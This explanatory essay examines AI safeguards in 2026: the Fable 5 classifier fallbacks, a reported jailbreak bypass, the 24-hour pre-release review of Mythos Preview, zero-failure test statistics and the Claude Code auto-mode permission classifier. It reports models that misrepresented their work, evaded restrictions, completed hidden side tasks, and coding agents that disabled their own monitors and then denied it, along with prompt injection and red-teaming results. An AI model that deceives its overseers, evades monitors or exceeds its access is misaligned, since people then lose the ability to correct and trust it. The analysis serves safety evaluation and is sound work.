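On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) calls them two configurations of the same model in its system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks.

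Classifiers monitor users' requests to Fable 5 and the model's answers. When one detects a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this older model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. It serves as a fallback, like the safe baseline policy in robotics, but it is safe mainly because it is weaker, whereas a warehouse robot is safe because it moves slowly and cautiously. The fallback therefore limits the extra harm that a stronger model could do, but Opus 4.8 still needs safeguards against the harm it could do itself.

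Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic expected fallbacks in under 5% of sessions. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested in shadow running would have refused 0.05% of traffic. The figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and the Fable 5 classifiers covered more subjects, but the Fable 5 settings were clearly much stricter.

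Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model then because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Much of that confidence probably came from how much the classifiers blocked, not from how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block cybersecurity requests that are clearly harmful, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which a defender might also ask for. They also block a band of requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this band the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. In effect, Anthropic lowered the threshold for blocking, accepting more false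 positives to get fewer misses.

A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, harmful ones normally score above 60, and a certain phrasing lowers a request's score by 20 points. With the threshold at 60, the phrasing gets through harmful requests that would otherwise have scored up to 80. Lowering the threshold to 20 limits it to requests that would have scored up to 40, which are ambiguous at worst. An attacker would then need a much stronger technique to get harmful requests through, though the margin gives no protection against a universal jailbreak.

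In biology the classifiers blocked almost every query. Anthropic gives two reasons in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and good and bad uses are hard to tell apart. For example, people who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Skilled attackers can therefore disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

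The alternative was to hold back the whole model until the classifiers improved, which Anthropic estimates would have taken "weeks or months". Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, so it could not easily have improved the classifiers much faster.

The choice seems reasonable for the subjects it covered. Programmers and lawyers got the new model at once, and a biology student still got an answer from a model only months old. A false positive therefore meant using the older of two good models. A developer with no older model to fall back on would have to refuse outright, which would make such a wide margin much harder to justify.

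### Complaints about false positives

Users began complaining immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He reported that the fallback was triggered on the first message of nearly every session, including one in which the only message was "hello". Other users filed similar reports. The article puts the number of users at 18 to 30 million, so even a low rate of false alarms affects many people.

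The classifiers also complicated outside testing. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score measured without them describes a model the public cannot use, while a score measured with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic changes the settings. Measured error rates for the classifiers themselves also apply to only one version on one date, and Anthropic changed the safeguards several times in the first two months.

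### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic had also included a safeguard against requests to help develop competing frontier language models. This one made Fable 5's help less effective without telling the user, whereas the others handed requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

After strong criticism, Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the rest. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden one can be narrower and released sooner, with very few false positives.

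This is a real advantage, as the weak results of self-assessment in live blocking showed. But secrecy has a serious drawback besides the loss of trust. Users can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one, so they don't report false positives, and the developer loses a useful source of corrections. The estimate of "very few" false positives would then be hard for outsiders to check. Making the safeguard visible gave up the advantage of secrecy but let users recognize and report mistakes. Anthropic warned that they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

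Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. His objection is to the rule, so a more accurate classifier would not resolve it.

### The reported bypass and the new classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both forms of the model after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

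Anthropic then tested how much the bypass had exposed. It found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could produce the same results, and concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin. If so, the margin worked as intended, because the classifier's mistake exposed nothing dangerous. Anthropic has the most to gain from this assessment, but researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both the old and new versions were extraordinarily strong.

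Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The 99% catch rate is for one known technique and is almost no guide to how well the safeguard would catch the next one. Similarly, Sangfor would have learned little about attacks in an unfamiliar language from retraining on gambling requests. Each such repair also adds some false positives, which accumulate unless the developer later finds a more precise rule.

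Partly for this reason, Anthropic and several partners have started to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other tools already offer
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

This would be more useful than a count of misses. A classifier that misses 50 requests a weaker model would have answered anyway is safer than one that misses a single request for something new and devastating. For the most severe cases, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and a programme for security researchers to submit them. Because a classifier can't detect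 its own misses, the monitoring and the programme help the developer learn of them sooner.

### The August retraining

Anthropic staff rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, or set of written rules, to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and replaced the old version on 7 August.

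In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that fell back to a less capable model dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people with everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, and doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

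The update came 59 days after the launch, which suggests that "weeks or months" was an honest estimate of how long the wait would have been. If Anthropic had waited for this classifier, nobody outside its partner programmes would have had the model before August.

The rules could improve this quickly partly because experts can read blocked questions and judge them without answering them.

Anthropic has not published a miss rate for either version. It says only that it verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Without miss rates, the 85% drop in fallbacks is hard to interpret. Suppose the launch version missed one harmful request in 1,000. If the new version also misses one in 1,000, the classifier has become much more accurate. If it misses one in 50, it lets through 20 times as many harmful requests, and some of the drop came from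 blocking less.

If the new classifier catches every harmful request that the old one caught, then all the fallbacks that disappeared were false positives, and at least 85% of the biology fallbacks in June were unnecessary. One would expect this from a classifier that blocked nearly the whole subject.

A developer also has to make sure the classifier is running where it should. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The disclosure led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A published miss rate would not have revealed the gap, because such rates normally come from tests with the classifier switched on.

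### Access for verified users

A classifier that processes only the conversation often cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one. The developer can instead verify the user's identity and relax the safeguards for that person. Mythos 5 works this way for its cybersecurity partners. At the launch, Anthropic also planned a programme for some biomedical researchers, which VKTR describes as removing the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeping the cybersecurity ones. This limits the damage if the check fails, because a dishonest biologist would still face the cybersecurity safeguards.

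By August, Anthropic was promising professional biologists access through this kind of route rather than through a better general classifier. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive biology safeguards for people who qualify. This seems sensible, because the requests that are still blocked are ones that good and bad users could word identically, and more training on text alone may not separate them.

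A developer that expects to restrict access to certain users has to build the checks for verifying them before launch. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so its suspension in June extended to every user. Checks can also miss an impostor or produce a false positive by rejecting a real researcher who lacks the right paperwork.

### The first day inside the company

A developer usually uses its own model before anyone else does. Inside the company, the model can write code, run experiments and work on the systems that train and monitor later models. Falling back to a weaker model for requests on risky subjects gives little protection here, because the main concern is what the model does without being asked.

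Before Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, staff could use a new model as soon as tests during training looked good enough. For Mythos Preview the company added a 24-hour review, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card. During that day only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it in tools such as Claude Code, where it acts on its own. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen checks at the same time. They included:

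- an automated audit of the model's behaviour, repeated on a version that the researchers had altered to make it less likely to notice that it was in a test
- tests of its ability to evade safeguards
- checks for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how well it could reason without writing anything down
- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had given to coding agents, with monitoring
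- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, or important cryptographic keys

Research leaders reviewed a summary before lifting the restriction.

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent harmful goals. The model refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. When one tester gave it malicious hidden instructions, it told the user about them. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes hidden planning more plausible. And it sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it had not.

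The first two of these weaknesses matter a great deal for a learned overseer. An unchanged monitor that worked on the previous model may work less well on the new one from the first day. The review gave an early warning of this but could not provide a better monitor.

### What a 24-hour review misses

Anthropic calls the review a coarse check on the most acute risks. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviours appeared only after the review, during monitored use inside the company.

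The company gives several reasons. The automated auditor had trouble faking the very long tasks in which problems were most likely. A small group of testers could not produce the variety of situations that the whole staff would, so restricting access made the test less realistic. The short deadline led people to look for blatant failures.

Some of the behaviours were also very rare. Using the rates that Anthropic published from its monitoring, one can calculate how many cases a reviewer would need for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once:

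| Behaviour | Rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more access than intended during training | 0.2% of training episodes | 1,500 |
| Trying to get round network restrictions during training | 0.05% of training episodes | 6,000 |
| Trying to get round a restriction during internal use | under 0.01% of completions | over 30,000 |
| Clear dishonesty during internal use | under 0.0002% of completions | over 1.5 million |

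The last column is calculated as if the monitor recognises the behaviour every time, so the real numbers are higher. A handful of testers could not have read 1.5 million completions in a day. They could run automated checks on many recorded requests, as the review did, but according to the system card, the testing still did not push the model hard enough on long tasks.

In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it was considering whether it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could pass a review of any length. Anthropic considers the rate low enough for the results to remain informative, but it had not used this method on earlier models, so it cannot compare the rate with theirs.

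Anthropic's staff did much of the testing of Mythos Preview by using it. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. This spared the public but exposed Anthropic's own systems to the risk. Offline monitoring reviews the model's actions after they happen and cannot undo them. In a few cases, the model put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, and Anthropic added blocking measures only after discovering these incidents.

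The review was still worth doing because it took one day and could have caught a blatantly dangerous model. Anthropic plans to repeat it, with practice runs on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

### How the company judged the remaining risk

*Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which Anthropic published with the model, divides the risk into two parts, whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. If a model made one serious attempt a year and the safeguards stopped 90% of attempts, one would succeed every ten years on average. Both parts are less certain for a new model, because staff have had little time to observe it and it may be better at evading the safeguards.

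Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It gave less weight than before to the argument that earlier models had caused no disaster, because the jump in ability was larger. It also could not rely on limited permissions, because staff used the model widely as an autonomous agent. The company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed a significant risk with this model, but it said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

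By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning abilities to act harmfully without anyone noticing. It claims only that Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model is broadly misaligned without anyone knowing. The argument therefore depends heavily on the model not being harmful or capable enough to test those safeguards.

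### METR's reviews

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' still limited abilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

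If the main protection is that models have limited abilities, that protection weakens with every new model. A finding of "low risk" in July therefore gives little reassurance about a model that finishes training in December, even if the company keeps every safeguard in place.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and reviewers who see only the company's own account can find weak arguments more easily than missing facts. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

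METR had extensive access to private data for a second review, which examined the risk that AI systems would speed up AI research. The resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. The threshold is useful only if someone can tell when it has been crossed, and the August blog post notes that the best of Anthropic's task-based tests for this threat had stopped distinguishing between strong models.

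### Agents that switched off their monitors

Monitoring during internal use works only while the monitor is running. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine coding work (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol turned off the security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat application. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

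OpenAI has not established whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, and says it has no satisfying explanation. The first case looks more like a misunderstood instruction, since an alert is a kind of message. The false denial in the second case is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, though models also misreport their work when no monitor is involved, as Mythos Preview did.

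The developer can act without settling the question. In both cases the agent had permission to change its own monitor. Engineers who build Simplex controllers prevent the complex controller from changing the decision module, and companies can protect monitors in the same way by storing their settings where the agent cannot change them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls. A second system that raises an alarm when a monitor stops reporting would also have caught both cases, whatever the motive.

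People can create the same gap by accident. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Research on AI control looks for ways to use a model safely without trusting it. During this period, it relies on weaker, better-trusted models to do most of the monitoring and on scarce human review for the cases they flag.

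### Waiting before a model helps build the next

A 24-hour review leaves little time to improve a monitor before the new model starts work on its successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a longer gap in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlines a law for frontier AI companies. The law would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones.

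Amodei's proposed speed limit, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei presents the waiting period as a way to draw a line on a continuous scale of AI involvement in AI development. Companies have used AI for years for small tasks such as filtering data, and nobody objects to that. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei considers dangerous.

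As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay.

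The company's commitment for the 14 days rules out only research aimed at improving capabilities, so staff could presumably still use the model for other work under monitoring. That would reveal much more than leaving the model unused, because monitored use is how Anthropic found the worst behaviours of Mythos Preview.

Critics who want slower development mainly object that the wait is too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of a canyon, and the proposal to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour when the driver needs to stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous point, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

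Lifland is more favourable and calls waiting periods promising, but wants longer ones. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland writes, modelled how far they would push back two milestones. The model assumes generously that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
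|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. The delays are shorter than the waits added up over several generations, probably because people and older models continue the research in the meantime. For the six-week training delay, the same modelling gives a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

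Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two are measuring different things. The delay may do almost nothing to slow progress, but it allows six weeks to prepare safeguards before there is a model to guard, which is about 40 times the length of the review that Mythos Preview received.

Commentators disagree more deeply about how much time the safeguards need. Lifland expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress. Because that is longer than the US lead over China, Lifland thinks it would require an international agreement, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking one. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the technology's benefits are great, but he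 adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the premise that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

If the critics are right about the time needed, neither 14 nor 90 days would make an overseer trustworthy for a much stronger model. Waits this short could still help developers find blatant faults and repair monitors that the new model can evade. Competition is also a reason to prefer a law to a voluntary promise. A company with a lead of a few months could lose most of it by waiting 90 days alone, whereas a rule that bound every US company would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged.

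Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than make each step depend on whether safeguards have kept pace with capabilities. Such a cap does not require anyone to judge how safe a model is. The first 60 to 90 days of Amodei's waiting period do not require this either, but the agency that decides whether to extend the period would have to make that judgement, using tests like the ones that missed the worst behaviours of Mythos Preview.

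## Deciding when a learned overseer may take over

Human guards, fallbacks and restricted releases all take time or make the system less useful, so developers want to replace them as soon as the learned overseer is good enough. Before switching, a developer has to estimate how often the overseer misses harmful cases and compare that rate with the rate for the guard it would replace.

### What a test without misses proves

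Suppose an overseer catches all of n harmful test cases. Its true miss rate, p, may still be above zero, just as a robot can make 10 safe turns by luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of catching every case, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Harmful cases, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
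|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A developer who wants to claim a miss rate "below 1%" therefore needs about 300 cases without a miss, and "below 0.1%" requires about 3,000. If the overseer misses one case, the 1% claim requires about 470 cases, and if it misses two, about 630. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests an automated evaluator, found no errors among 20 components and so reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the error rate rather than zero.

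In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies similar arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and concludes that existing test suites are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. Even if 100,000 tests found no harm, the odds that the true harm rate is one in 200,000 rather than one in 100,000 would rise by less than a factor of two.

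Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per test. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a red-teaming campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe improve ninefold. Ordinary testing would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But a failed campaign provides no evidence if it would succeed equally often against safe and unsafe systems, and developers rarely know either success rate.

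### Why the test cases must resemble later ones

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same mix as the cases the overseer will judge later. If 300 test requests are rewordings of one request, they may give little more evidence than one case. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about AI companies' published tests, some of which count repeated attempts at the same task.

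A change in the guarded system can also make the assumption false, as it did for the grid-world Blocker that passed its held-out test and later let the agent into the water. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have calibrated a system to pass the test, which can also make the assumption false. They should therefore reserve cases that nobody uses for training or choosing the threshold.

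An overseer that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of harmful cases, so the developer also has to measure false positives. These are much easier to measure than misses because harmless cases are plentiful. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, collecting 300 dangerous ones takes about 3 million real actions, and somebody has to identify them. Developers therefore usually measure false positives on real traffic and rely partly on synthetic cases or red-teaming to measure misses.

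### Shadow running and staged release

Before a handover, a developer can use shadow running, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. Hospitals call this a silent trial. A cautious handover has five steps:

1. The developer tests the overseer on old cases held back from training and fixes the threshold.
2. The overseer judges live cases, and a log records its verdicts. The existing guard makes every decision without seeing them.
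3. The developer compares the log with what happened, corrects any faults, and repeats the shadow run on new cases.
4. A small group uses the overseer for real, with limited permissions and a person approving its decisions.
5. The developer releases it more widely and keeps monitoring it.

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a similar sequence for hospital laboratories and adds that staff should test the fallback before the pilot starts. The verdicts are hidden in the second step because a guard who sees them may start to follow them, which would make the guard and the overseer look more alike than they are.

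Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe in *The silent trial* how a shadow run caught a serious fault. They had trained a classifier on ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for a blockage. On old images held back from training, it caught 92% of the blocked kidneys and correctly cleared 69% of the others. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen blocked kidney scores higher than a randomly chosen unblocked one, was 0.90.

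From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the classifier on new patients while the doctors treated them as usual, without seeing its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The classifier caught all 136 blocked kidneys but also flagged all 387 unblocked ones, so its verdicts were useless even though its miss rate was below about 2% by the 3/n rule.

Kwong and colleagues first suspected that the new patients were different, because they were younger and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The training images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, and converting them to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the classifier on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys:

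| Test | AUC | Blocked kidneys caught | Unblocked kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Second silent trial, images only | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The repaired classifier missed one of 75 blocked kidneys, though it still raised a false alarm for almost half of the unblocked ones. The 75 sets of images came from 28 children, so they are not fully independent, and the true miss rate could easily be several per cent. The second trial was still essential because the team had used the first to find and fix the fault.

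Most shadow runs reveal smaller problems. *DEPLOYR* reports that 12 classifiers that predict laboratory results generally had an AUC several percentage points lower in silent trials than on old records, partly because some data were not available in time. It recommends basing the final decision on the results of the silent trials. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, performance also fell during three months of silent use on 884 clinical notes, which the paper attributes to changes in patients and in how staff wrote their notes.

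Developers can also use a shadow run to choose settings. Hospital staff in Manchester had to choose which of a chest X-ray system's 124 possible findings should move a patient up the queue. They used a shadow run to predict how the system would affect their workload, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

A coding agent or an attacker may try something else after being blocked, whereas a kidney does not react to the classifier's verdict. Shadow running cannot reveal these reactions because it blocks nothing, so a small pilot with real blocking is still necessary.

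### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before editing files or running commands on a user's computer. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users turned the prompts off altogether. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier takes over the approvals.

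According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read files run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because users can review them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which at launch was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a set of written rules.

In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block an action if in doubt. Actions it clears run immediately. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action in a second stage, reasoning step by step before giving a final verdict. This saves computation because most actions never reach the second stage.

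The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a dangerous action. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. A separate probe checks those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Removing this text can leave the classifier without facts it needs. For example, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job from a list, the classifier cannot check whose job it is.

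When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After 3 consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no one is available to ask.

Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
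|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate could be higher still, because the sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, and so leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

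In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic had tried to fix this with different instructions but had found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

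### From preview to default

Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plan customers, with business customers due to get it within days. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised customers to use it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little harm. At the time, Anthropic described auto mode as much better than having no checks but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action.

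Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It gave results from a controlled study, real sessions and outside testing. By then, users were approving 97% of requests.

In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment set up for the purpose. They knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran either way.) The classifier judged the same commands:

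| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue explains only part of people's poor performance, because they missed more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start.

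The table also shows that a person would add little as a second check. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, people blocked only 6. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have interrupted the user throughout the session.

### How far to trust the comparison

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the developer ran the comparison, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they did not know the code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted somebody's files. An engineer working on a company's live database would probably be more careful and recognise more mistakes. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

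Evidence from real use suggests that people often do not review individual commands. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and Anthropic found that nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically. But the 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most requests are for harmless commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when the decision is larger.

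Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The figures also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

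### Outside red-teaming

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

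Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks include the ones Anthropic used to make the improvements, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of progress.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios 10 times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Applied to the 72 scenarios, the 3/n rule puts the success rate below about 4%. Counting all 720 attempts would lower that limit to about 0.4%, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent.

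The test provides even less information about the classifier, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. With the permission checks off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one success in 720 attempts even if the classifier did nothing.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action. But he points out that 11% of dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He describes a software package with instructions to download files before running its tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it fetches could steal the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

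### An independent test with 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the original version of auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The agent had to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or code branches. Each request had a fixed list of permitted targets among similar ones that the agent had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers when some of those jobs belonged to a colleague.

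The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected a target outside the permitted list. Auto mode allowed 115 of these, or 81%, compared with Anthropic's 17%. Part of the gap arises because the classifier does not check edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. In these tests, some project files held the records of jobs and stored data, so when the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an item, it could edit a file instead. Such edits account for 51 of the 115 misses.

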